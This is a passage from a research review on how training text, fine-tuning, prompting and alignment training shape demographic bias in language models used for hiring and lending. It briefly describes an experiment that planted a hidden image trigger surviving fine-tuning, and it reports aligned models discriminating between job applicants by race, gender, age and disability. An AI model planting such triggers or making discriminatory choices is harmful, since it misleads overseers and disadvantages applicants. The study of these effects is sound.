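Trhlik and colleagues then removed the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labeled toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and by more than when they removed the same number of harmless sentences. Having a larger model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the toxic sentences had surprisingly little effect. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's biases. If so, developers who use a model to clean or replace human text could lose some of the benefit.

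These are the best-controlled experiments on whole training sets, but they measure only preferences between sentences. The model is too weak for more advanced tests, let alone for assessing an applicant. Trhlik and colleagues present it as a way to find promising methods that others should then check on larger models.

The evidence from larger models is less consistent. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their mix of training text. Leaving out Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to 50% on both stereotype tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

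Some of these differences are probably noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of a smaller, 410-million-parameter model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The standard deviation of their StereoSet scores was 0.84 points. At that level of noise, the highest and lowest scores of five models trained on an identical mix would typically differ by about 2 points. Five models trained on different blends of two collections scored between 61.0% and 63.5%, a range of 2.5 points, with no steady rise or fall as the blend changed. Scores for some types of bias were far noisier, and those for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds. Researchers who train only one model on each dataset could therefore easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

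### What balancing a dataset does

Swapping the gender in every gendered sentence does more than equalise the number of mentions. If a collection of text had 1,000 sentences about men and 500 about women, each mentioning either engineering or nursing, one could balance it by doubling the sentences about women or by adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence.

| Text | Men, engineering | Men, nursing | Women, engineering | Women, nursing |
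|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Sentences about women doubled | 900 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Flipped copy of every sentence added | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

Doubling the sentences about women gives both groups 1,000 sentences, but engineering still appears in 90% of those about men and 20% of those about women, so the stereotype remains. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every original sentence instead makes the share 67% for both.

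Researchers have also tried balancing data during fine-tuning, when a model already trained on general text is trained further on one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They had removed the pronouns, but the model still identified male surgeons correctly more often than female surgeons. They then discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The gaps between men and women hardly changed, and across occupations the new gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

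One likely reason is that other words still revealed a person's gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT at the bank Wells Fargo, and balancing failed again. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that the model represented most similarly to "he" and "she". This time the gap shrank in every occupation. In a real decision, though, deleting words that hint at gender may also remove descriptions of relevant experience.

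So equal counts are a poor remedy for this kind of bias, and changing what the text associates with each group works better. But flipped sentences can be unrealistic or ignore the social context of the changed word, as Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. The problem is worse for a group with no ready counterpart. "He" can replace "she" in most sentences, but there is no equivalent swap for a sentence about someone who left a job because the office had no ramp.

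### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes a model learns from general text persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in a specific task. The hypothesis covers only part of how training data affects decisions, because it starts with a bias the model already has and doesn't address which text produced that bias.

Early evidence conflicted on whether reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning makes the fine-tuned versions fairer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin and Barbieri, 2021) found that it could. Steed and colleagues found little benefit. They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning by adding random noise to it, by removing the direction in its word representations that corresponds to gender, or by skipping its general training. None of these changes did much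 to the gaps in occupation classification. However strongly they removed the gender direction, the fine-tuned model remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". A model without general training developed nearly the same pattern of gaps as one with it (correlation 0.93).

The fine-tuning data explained much more than the original model's bias did. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the original model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%, and in the wrong direction. Surprisingly, balancing the biographies still didn't help. Steed and colleagues conclude that the share of women is only a proxy for subtler differences in how people write about men and women.

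Their second task gave a different result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and measured how it treated comments that mention groups such as gay or Jewish people. After they removed all mentions of 50 such terms from the fine-tuning data, the model's biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with those it had before, and it even labeled the single word "gay" as toxic. In a version with no general training, the correlation was only 0.09. The comparison is imperfect because that version was a much weaker classifier, with 67% accuracy on the full data against 94%. But it suggests that when the task data contain nothing about a group, the model uses associations it learned from general text.

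Image models can also keep a bias after fine-tuning. For *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained a model on it. They then fine-tuned the model on other collections with no yellow squares. Adding a square to a picture still made the fine-tuned model misclassify it. The effect appeared even when few of the original pictures had squares, and adding squares to more of them didn't reliably make it stronger.

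They repeated the test with a bias about people. The original collection of faces contained mostly older men and younger women, so a model trained on it tended to label men as old. The model still did so after they retrained its last layer on a collection with equal numbers of old and young people of both sexes.

*From Global to Local* (2025) tested systems built on CLIP models, which link pictures to text. It reports that bias did not pass consistently from the CLIP models to these systems, and that the systems' internal representations grew more alike with further training. Further training with enough data can apparently override differences between the starting models.

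### Bias under prompting

Many organisations adapt a language model without fine-tuning it, by writing a prompt that describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias persists through this kind of adaptation in versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

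They used WinoBias again. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. A model that chose "carpenter" for 80% of male pronouns and 50% of female ones would score 30 points for that occupation. They measured this first in plain text completion, where they call it intrinsic bias, and again with the sentence presented as a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model.

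Most of these models had already been through instruction training, so their intrinsic bias is not strictly that of a base model. But Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Mistral and Falcon without instruction training, and the correlation was 0.96 to 0.98. For other characteristics, they used questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status and at least 0.98 for age, but it was as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

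Bias was much stronger when the pronoun in a sentence could refer to either person. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average gap was 49 points for these sentences and 7 points for sentences in which only one reading made sense. If the same holds for decisions about people, bias would affect borderline applications most.

They also tried prompts meant to reduce bias. These are some of the results for the same Llama model:

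| Prompt | Average gap (points) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Request for gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Model first answers with neutral placeholders | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in the job are of the less expected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Asking the model to be fair barely helped, and asking it to explain stereotypes made matters slightly worse. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), asked the model to embrace gender bias, which raised the average gap only to 32.8 points. The pattern across occupations seems hard to change in either direction with a simple instruction.

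Neutral placeholders worked well for this Llama model, though they lowered its accuracy on clear sentences from 95% to 90%. They left the correlation at 0.95 for Mistral and 0.93 for Falcon. The negative correlation shows that false statements about who does which job shrank the gap partly by reversing it, so a lender could hardly use an equivalent prompt. Giving Llama 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, with the most biased occupations appearing most often, reduced the gap to 15 points but left the correlation at 0.91. No method that Sivakumar and colleagues tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

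### Why fine-tuning and prompting can differ

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and prompting doesn't. A simple model of lending, adapted from an example by Salman and colleagues, shows why this matters and why fine-tuning sometimes fails anyway. Let the model give each feature of an application, x, a weight, w, and let the probability of approval be σ(w·x), where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. For each training example with the correct answer y (1 for approve, 0 for decline), fine-tuning changes the weights by

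$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

where η sets the size of each step. The change to any one weight is proportional to the value of its feature. Suppose one feature is 1 if the application mentions a wheelchair and 0 if it doesn't, and the model starts with a weight of −0.5 on it. An applicant who would otherwise have a 50% chance of approval then has a 38% chance. If no application in the bank's fine-tuning data mentions a wheelchair, the feature is always 0, so the weight never changes. The bank could train on a million perfectly fair decisions and still have the same penalty at the end.

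If the data include creditworthy wheelchair users correctly labeled "approve", each example raises the weight. If the bank's past decisions were unfair, those decisions could lower it instead. The weight ends up reflecting the bank's data more than the text the model originally learned from. Steed and colleagues found roughly the same for occupations.

A language model doesn't store what it learns about disabled people in separate weights, so training on other applicants can affect how it treats disabled ones. But the experiments broadly suggest that fine-tuning overrides earlier associations about a group when the new data contains enough material about that group. The biographies contained plenty of material about men and women, so fine-tuning had more influence than the earlier training. When the group terms were removed from the Wikipedia comments, the earlier associations survived. Salman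 and colleagues also found that the amount of retraining matters. When they put yellow squares evenly across all types of picture in the new collection, retraining the whole network removed the planted bias, but retraining only its last layer did not.

Prompting a model does not change its weights. Instructions and examples can alter the model's internal activations and so its answer, but associations learned in training remain in the parameters and can reappear with a different prompt. A bank that prompts an off-the-shelf model therefore has more reason to worry about the model's original training, while one that fine-tunes a model on its own records has more reason to worry about those records.

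Differences in model size and design could explain part of the disagreement between the fine-tuning and prompting studies. Most of the fine-tuning studies used small models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words, while the prompting studies used much larger models that write text. Measurement could also contribute, since several older studies used one kind of test before adaptation and another after it, which tends to weaken any correlation. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this by using the same measure before and after adaptation.

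### Correlation between two bias scores

A high correlation gives little information about how much bias remains. If a prompt cut the gap for every occupation to a tenth of its original size, the correlation would be exactly 1. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average gap fell by more than half, from 22 points in plain text completion to 10 in multiple-choice questions, but the occupations kept much the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.94.

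Nor does a correlation show that one bias caused the other. Steed and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 between RoBERTa's bias before and after fine-tuning in their two tasks, yet changing the first bias had little effect on the second. They explain this by a common cause, the culture that shaped both sets of text. Say that each occupation has a cultural stereotype C, and that the model's bias before fine-tuning (U) and after it (D) each equal C plus independent noise e. Then

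$$\text{corr}(U, D) = \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{\text{Var}(C) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If the stereotype and the noise vary equally, the correlation is 0.5 even though U has no effect on D.

In the prompting studies, both scores come from the same parameters and the same sentences, so we would expect them to be related. The high correlations are good evidence that a bias persists when the format of the question changes. They can't show where the bias came from, because the studies didn't vary the training data, and Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

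*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that parameter changes that reduce bias in base models also work in the instruction-trained versions of Llama and Mistral. This suggests that both versions store the bias in similar parameters. The paper takes this as a sign that the bias becomes set during general training, but the result can't identify the text responsible.

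Yahia and colleagues come closer by measuring the text itself. For each sentence in the two stereotype tests, they calculated how much more often the stereotyped words appeared together in samples of the training data than the opposite words did. Models favoured a stereotype more strongly when the text did, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent in untrained models and appeared within the first 2,000 steps of training in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. It is still a correlation, and words that often appear together may differ from others in ways that the adjustments miss. The pronoun edits by Nadkarni and colleagues make it much more credible that the training text causes the bias for gender and jobs. There seems to be no equivalent experiment for disability.

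## Comparisons of the same models before and after alignment training

Researchers can compare a base model with the aligned model that its developer made from it. If the two respond differently to the same task, alignment training probably caused the difference, because the aligned model started from the base model's parameters. Researchers don't have to retrain either model, so they can study much larger models than those in the experiments that edited training text. But alignment training combines example conversations, preference judgments and often reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't separate their effects, let alone isolate the effect of how often one group appears in the training data.

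### A hiring test on 29 models

Wang and colleagues built artificial job applicants for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they drew 100 profiles from public statistics on education, experience and skills. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions of past jobs without using names or pronouns. They made eight versions of each profile, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A standard block near the top of each résumé listed these three attributes next to a declaration of the right to work.

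Each model read 400 pairs of résumés per occupation, 70,800 in total, and answered "1" or "2" to pick a candidate. The two candidates always came from different profiles, so they differed in qualifications and often in group as well. A regression then separated the two influences:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \beta_F F + \beta_B B + \beta_D D + \gamma \cdot Q + \lambda\,O$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model picks candidate 1 and candidate 2. F, B and D represent how the candidates differ in gender, race and disability, Q represents how they differ in qualifications, and O indicates which candidate came first on the page. Each β is the log discrimination ratio for a group, with qualifications held equal.

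Twenty of the models were aligned, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their ratios were +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. If two candidates are otherwise equal, these models would choose a woman over a man 53.0% of the time, a Black candidate over a White one 52.0% of the time, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48.3% of the time. These gaps are as large as the effect of six months to a year of additional education on the models' choices.

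Human employers have treated Black and disabled applicants worse than the models do. Wang and colleagues compare the models with a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. Its log ratios are +0.04 for women, −0.38 for Black applicants and −0.53 for disabled applicants. By comparison, the models reverse the racial gap, triple the advantage for women and penalize disabled applicants about an eighth as much. The comparison is loose because employers could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one. The human figure for race also depends heavily on the source, and was only −0.09 in a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies.

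To measure what alignment training did, Wang and colleagues used ten pairs of base and aligned models: five from Alibaba's Qwen family, three from Meta's Llama and two from Olmo 3. These are the regression weights for the ten pairs:

| Difference between candidates | Base models | Aligned models | Aligned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 |
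| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 |
| Has the technology skills for the job | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.4 |
| General skills one standard deviation higher | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.1 |

Alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models' effects were very small. The base models' advantage for women has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.017 to 0.034, and the increase would be about 650% if the true value were at the bottom of that range and about 270% if it were at the top. The study's first version, from May 2026, covered 27 models and reported increases of 325%, 330%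 and 171%, in the same order. The directions have stayed the same, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The disability penalty also varied with the job and the résumé. In aligned models it was −0.037 in the occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers and −0.095 in those with the largest, after adjustment for wages and total employment. Base models did not show this pattern. The result fits poorly with a simple theory that models penalise disabled people in occupations where they are rare.

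Candidates with no work history also fared worse. Their résumés had no job descriptions, which also hid their general skills from the model, and the disability penalty grew from −0.072 to −0.121. Wang and colleagues see a parallel with statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker relies more on a person's group when it knows less about the person. But the advantage for women fell from 0.136 to 0.096 without a work history, when it should have grown if the models had relied more on a favourable generalisation about women.

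### Whether the disability penalty really grew

In the table, alignment training raised the disability penalty by 152%, but it raised the weight on each of the five qualifications by more, between 235% and 352%. Relative to those qualifications, the penalty therefore shrank by between 25% and 44%. For example, a base model penalises a disability about as much as it rewards 1.6 years of education (0.0345 / 0.0214), while an aligned model penalises it about as much as 0.9 years (0.0871 / 0.0967). This is a problem for the claim that alignment training worsened the treatment of disabled candidates.

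The pattern also held when Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of all the models with two machine-learning methods that don't assume every factor adds to the log odds. With both methods, the disability penalty was about three times as large in aligned models as in base models, and the effect of every qualification grew by a larger factor.

To see why all the weights might rise together, suppose that a model gives each pair of candidates a hidden score y and picks candidate 1 whenever the score is above zero:

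$$y = \alpha \cdot x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here x stands for the differences between the candidates, α for how much the model cares about each of them, and σ for the amount of random noise, ε, in its choices. A logistic regression sees only the choices. It can't recover α itself and estimates the ratio

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}$$

If alignment training cut the noise to a quarter and left the model's preferences unchanged, every weight would become four times as large. Even without training, halving the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, would roughly double every weight.

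Base models give very noisy answers on this task because they haven't been trained to follow an instruction to answer "1" or "2". Wang and colleagues excluded one base model because it needed too many retries to give valid answers. For the other nine, the regression included every qualification but predicted the choices no better than chance. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was −0.003, compared with 0.289 for the aligned models. A base model's small demographic gaps may therefore mean only that it was barely doing the task.

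Sociologists have argued about this problem for decades. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates it with the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. An extra published article appeared to raise a man's odds of promotion by 8% and a woman's by 4%. But women's careers may have varied more for reasons the data didn't record, which alone would shrink all the regression weights for women. Once Allison allowed for this, the difference between the two effects was no longer statistically significant. *Logistic regression* (2009) extends the warning to comparisons between samples and over time, even when the regressions use the same variables.

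Allison also suggests a way round the problem. If at least one factor truly matters equally in both groups, the ratio of its two weights gives the ratio of the noise, and one can rescale the rest. Suppose that aligned and base models care equally about qualifications. The qualification weights then imply a multiplier of about four, and the group gaps can be split into a part that comes from rescaling and a remainder:

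| Group | Base gap × 4 | Gap in aligned models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.102 | +0.126 | +0.024 |
| Black candidates | +0.075 | +0.096 | +0.021 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.138 | −0.087 | +0.051 |

On this reading, alignment training amplified preferences that the base models already had and then moved all three groups slightly upwards. The remainders for women and Black candidates are small enough to be chance, while the remainder for disabled candidates is nearly three standard errors from zero, by a rough calculation from the published errors. The ranking of the three groups depends on the multiplier. At 3.4, the lowest of the qualification ratios, women gain about 0.04 and disabled candidates about 0.03. But the remainder for disabled candidates is positive at every multiplier in the range, so there is no sign in the data that alignment training taught these models a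 specific bias against disabled people.

The assumption behind the calculation could be wrong. Alignment training may well both increase the weight a model gives to qualifications and make its choices less noisy, and a regression on choices can't separate the two effects.

There is also a good case for taking the original weights at face value. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that the scale problem matters only to someone interested in the hidden score, and that the weights correctly describe the yes-or-no outcome. That outcome is what matters to a job applicant. Whatever the cause, a disabled candidate's chance of being selected over an equally qualified rival fell from 49.1% with the base models to 47.8% with the aligned ones.

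The aligned models disadvantage disabled candidates more than their base versions do, which matters to anyone choosing between the two for hiring. But the base models already showed this disadvantage, at more than eight standard errors from zero, so alignment training may not be where it began. If alignment training mostly amplified an existing disadvantage, the original cause lies in the general training text (or in alignment-like material that developers mixed into it, as with Olmo 3), and adding disability content to the alignment data may not address it.

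### The evidence from alignment data

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the disability penalty to the underrepresentation of disability in alignment data. As evidence, they cite a count of Olmo 3's safety conversations, in which disability appears less often than either gender or race.

The counts only partly fit the explanation. Disability fits, with the least material of every kind and the worst outcome. But the reported shortfalls imply that race has about 16% more content on treatment than gender does, and about 10% more on equal standing. If such content produced the advantages, Black candidates should have gained more than women, but they gained less (0.077 against 0.101). The explanation could still hold if simple mentions matter most, since gender has more of them, but then separating out content on treatment and equal standing adds nothing to it.

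With only three groups, this kind of pattern could also easily arise by chance. Even if the amount of material had no influence, the group with the least of it would have the worst outcome one time in three. Eight of the ten model pairs come from Qwen and Llama, whose alignment data Wang and colleagues didn't count. Olmo 3 itself is unusual because its aligned 7-billion-parameter version shows the largest disability effect in the study, although the contrast between disability and the other two groups remains when it is excluded.

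The conversations come from three collections, WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, which are mainly meant to teach a model which requests to refuse and how to resist manipulation. This training might also affect how a model chooses between job applicants, though that would be surprising. The study didn't change any data, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on more disability content would have chosen differently.

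The study also looked inside the models. For 1,770 pairs, both candidates started as White men without a disability, and the researchers then changed one label for the first candidate, for instance to disabled. They recorded the internal activations h at each layer before and after the change, and calculated

$$\text{effect} = (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}) \cdot (u_1 - u_2)$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the vectors that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the answers "1" and "2". A negative number means that the label pushes the model away from the first candidate. Subtracting the base model's average from the aligned model's gives the shift due to alignment training, and the shift was most negative for disability.

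This supports one step between data and decisions, the step from activations to the model's decision tendency, but it adds less evidence than it seems to. In the last layer, the calculation nearly reproduces the difference between the scores for "1" and "2", so it should agree with the hiring results almost by definition. Earlier layers can show where in the model the effect builds up, but not which training data caused it. The scale problem may apply here too, since a label can have a larger effect in an aligned model simply because everything in the résumé does.

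Differences in activations also don't always appear in a model's output. Fuentes and Mueller found that differences by race and gender didn't always show up in the difficulty of their models' answers. When the user also stated a relevant occupation, group differences in the expertise score usually narrowed in two of the three models but often widened in Gemma-2-9B. All three models were already aligned, so the experiment can't show whether alignment training created the differences or only kept them out of the answers.

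Swapping the alignment data separates the two sources of bias better. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) took two base models, each with its own set of instruction examples, and trained each model on both sets. The likely source of a bias is whatever the models with similar results have in common, either the instruction examples or the base model's earlier, general training. The test covered 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning), not bias against groups of people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) summarise the result as general training mattering most and instruction examples second. That fits the amplification account of the hiring results better than the alignment-data account, though a demographic bias might behave differently.

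### A second hiring study, with names and dates

There appears to be no direct replication of the hiring study. The closest is *Monocultural Biases* itself, from September 2026, which compares base and aligned models from ten developers, mostly with around 30 billion parameters. Bone and colleagues drew job vacancies and applicant profiles for 76 graduate occupations from large collections of online data. A model read a vacancy and two short profiles, then chose which applicant to interview. The researchers varied race and gender through names such as Emily Becker or Jamal Washington, and age through the year of graduation. No profile mentioned disability. Each model made 121,600 choices, including repetitions with each pair of profiles in both orders.

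On average, alignment training raised the callback rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants relative to White ones, and by 1.1 points for women relative to men. Wang and colleagues found shifts in the same directions, but these averages depend heavily on a few models. The shift for race is close to zero without Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, whose base models disfavoured Black names by about 7 points and whose aligned versions hardly did. The shift for gender falls to 0.5 points without Nvidia's Nemotron.

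The results for the two outliers, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, may be weak evidence about hiring. As base models, they almost ignored how well an applicant's skills and job title matched the vacancy. They had to answer with a name, and a base model could favour some names because they are more common in text. If so, the aligned models, which attend to the task, would appear to have lost a racial bias when they had only stopped guessing names.

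The results for age were more consistent. In the base models, applicants aged 45 to 58 had a callback rate 2.1 points lower than applicants aged 22 to 35, and alignment training widened the gap by 3.6 points. It lowered older applicants' callback rate relative to younger applicants in eight of the ten model families, by a median of 4.7 points, and raised it slightly in Falcon and Qwen. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, alignment training again lowered older applicants' scores relative to younger ones, by 0.075 points.

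Part of this penalty may reflect slower career progress rather than prejudice about age. The profiles listed a single job title, and someone who is a project engineer 30 years after graduating has had a slower career than someone with the same title after five. A model that processes profiles more accurately would be more likely to detect this difference. That part of the penalty would still fall on older people, but it would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

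The study measures callback rates in percentage points, so it doesn't rely on logistic regression. Noise still affects the results, because a model that chooses at random gives everyone a rate near 50%. Here too, qualifications mattered more in the aligned models. Averaged across the models, they explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' callback rates and 16.5% in the aligned models', while the share explained by race, gender and age rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

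Olmo 3 allows a closer look, because its developers released copies of the model from each stage of alignment training:

| Effect on callback rate (points) | Base | After example conversations | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Female | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Older | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

For this one model, nearly all the increase in the age penalty happened while the model learned from example conversations. Preference training and the final reinforcement learning had little effect. But the weight on matching skills also grew by a factor of 1.8 between the base and final versions, the same as the age penalty, and the weights on matching job titles and degrees grew by more. Amplification of the model's existing weights could therefore again account for the whole increase.

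After alignment training, the advantage for Black applicants disappeared in Olmo 3 but grew fivefold across the ten pairs in the other hiring study. One plausible reason is that the studies revealed applicants' race differently. Unlike a name on a profile, a line that reads "Black or African American" resembles the conversations about fair treatment in alignment data. If so, alignment training may have taught the models to respond more to explicit labels than to names, and tests with explicit labels would overstate the advantage that Black applicants receive in practice. Nobody seems to have tested both labels and names on the same models and résumés.

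The age result would fit the idea that models learn fair treatment only for the groups discussed in their alignment data, if those data seldom discuss age. Bone and colleagues didn't count how often age appears, but Olmo 3's data are public, so it would be fairly easy to check. If age appears as often as race, that would count against the idea.

Alignment training also made the models agree with one another more often. Bone and colleagues call an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person less than half the time. The share of applicants who were systemically excluded rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with aligned ones, mostly because the aligned models agreed on who was better qualified. With aligned models, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. When employers use different models, a gap of a few points in one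 model might lose an applicant one interview, but if most employers use models with the same gap, the same people lose out repeatedly.

### Aligned models as judges of text

A third comparison had models judge text rather than applicants. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of base and aligned versions. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy, all on five-point scales. Human annotators of known gender, age, race and education had rated the same texts. The researchers asked each model for its own rating, and then for a rating as a member of a particular group, for instance as a Black woman.

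They compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings, p, with the spread of ratings from real members of that group, q:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model's and the group's answers are at opposite ends of the scale. In one example, four women rated an angry comment about laws restricting women's control over their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, so its score was 0.67.

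Telling a base model which group to imitate brought it closer, on average, to every group. The same instruction moved aligned models closer to White annotators and men but further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest average loss was 0.033, for Black annotators, which is like moving 13% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. For offensiveness, the loss was 0.074, and for Black women 0.087. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups. Education doesn't fit that description well, since aligned models got closer to people with a high-school education or less and further from those with graduate degrees.

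The aligned models' ratings exaggerated the differences between groups or showed differences that the human ratings didn't. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling the aligned models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found emails less polite than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian person raised their politeness ratings. Most of the gains and losses in accuracy came from shifts in the ratings that had little to do with which group was named. For offensiveness and intimacy, naming a group tended to lower the base models' ratings, which brought them closer to the human ones, and to raise the aligned models' ratings, which moved them further away. For politeness,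 the models' ratings had started too low, so naming a group usually helped by raising them. The base models' improvement therefore doesn't mean that they reflected the differences between groups better.

Noise could also affect this comparison, because aligned models put most of their probability on one or two ratings while base models spread it widely. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each model's most likely rating. The base models still improved, and the effect kept the same direction for 14 of 16 groups. With a different prompt, in which the model states its own identity in an interview, the effect in the aligned models became negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men. The harm to minority groups is therefore reasonably robust, but the benefit to majority groups depends on the prompt's wording.

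The paper's abstract calls instruction tuning, the training on example conversations, "a possible source" of the asymmetry, but its conclusion says the comparison locates the asymmetry there. The abstract's claim is better supported, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the example conversations from that of the rest of alignment training. The study also didn't examine the alignment data, and imitating a group's opinions is a different task from deciding about its members. The closest connection to lending or hiring is indirect. Developers increasingly use aligned models in place of human annotators, and a model that misstates what Black annotators find offensive could pass that error on to models trained on its preference judgments.

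## Experiments on human preferences and reward models

Comparing a model before and after alignment training treats that training as a single step. Researchers can also study preference judgments and reward models separately. One experiment at Meta traced a reward model's influence on yes-or-no decisions about people.

### Who supplies the judgments

Developers publish little about the people whose preferences shape their models. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent public sets come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, often through outside vendors. A small contract costs about $500,000, and its default terms often forbid the buyer to publish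 the results. Many newer teams use another model's judgments or a ready-made reward model instead of human judges. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models isn't public either. For most commercial models, outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the judges belonged to any demographic group or whether that share affected the model.

When a model is the judge, its judgments can still resemble some people's more than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content-moderation judgments with those of annotators grouped by age, gender and region. In comparisons using three of the four datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the closest groups varied from model to model.

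Coyne argues that developers should draw annotators at random from a representative pool if the annotators are meant to represent the public, but should choose them for their judgment if they only apply the designers' views. Testing annotators against answers approved in advance selects for people who are likely to judge as the designers would. A workforce hired this way could match the population's demographics and still leave out much of its disagreement.

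Other quality checks can greatly change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If consistency varies between demographic groups, perhaps because some annotators work in a second language, a filter like this would also unintentionally change the demographic mix of annotators.

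### Training on different groups' judgments

The mix of annotators matters only if groups judge differently, which they don't always do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions was preferable in a described situation. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that showed a given trait at about the same rate. Similar averages can hide disagreements about particular situations, but they suggest that a different mix of annotators would change little on many topics.

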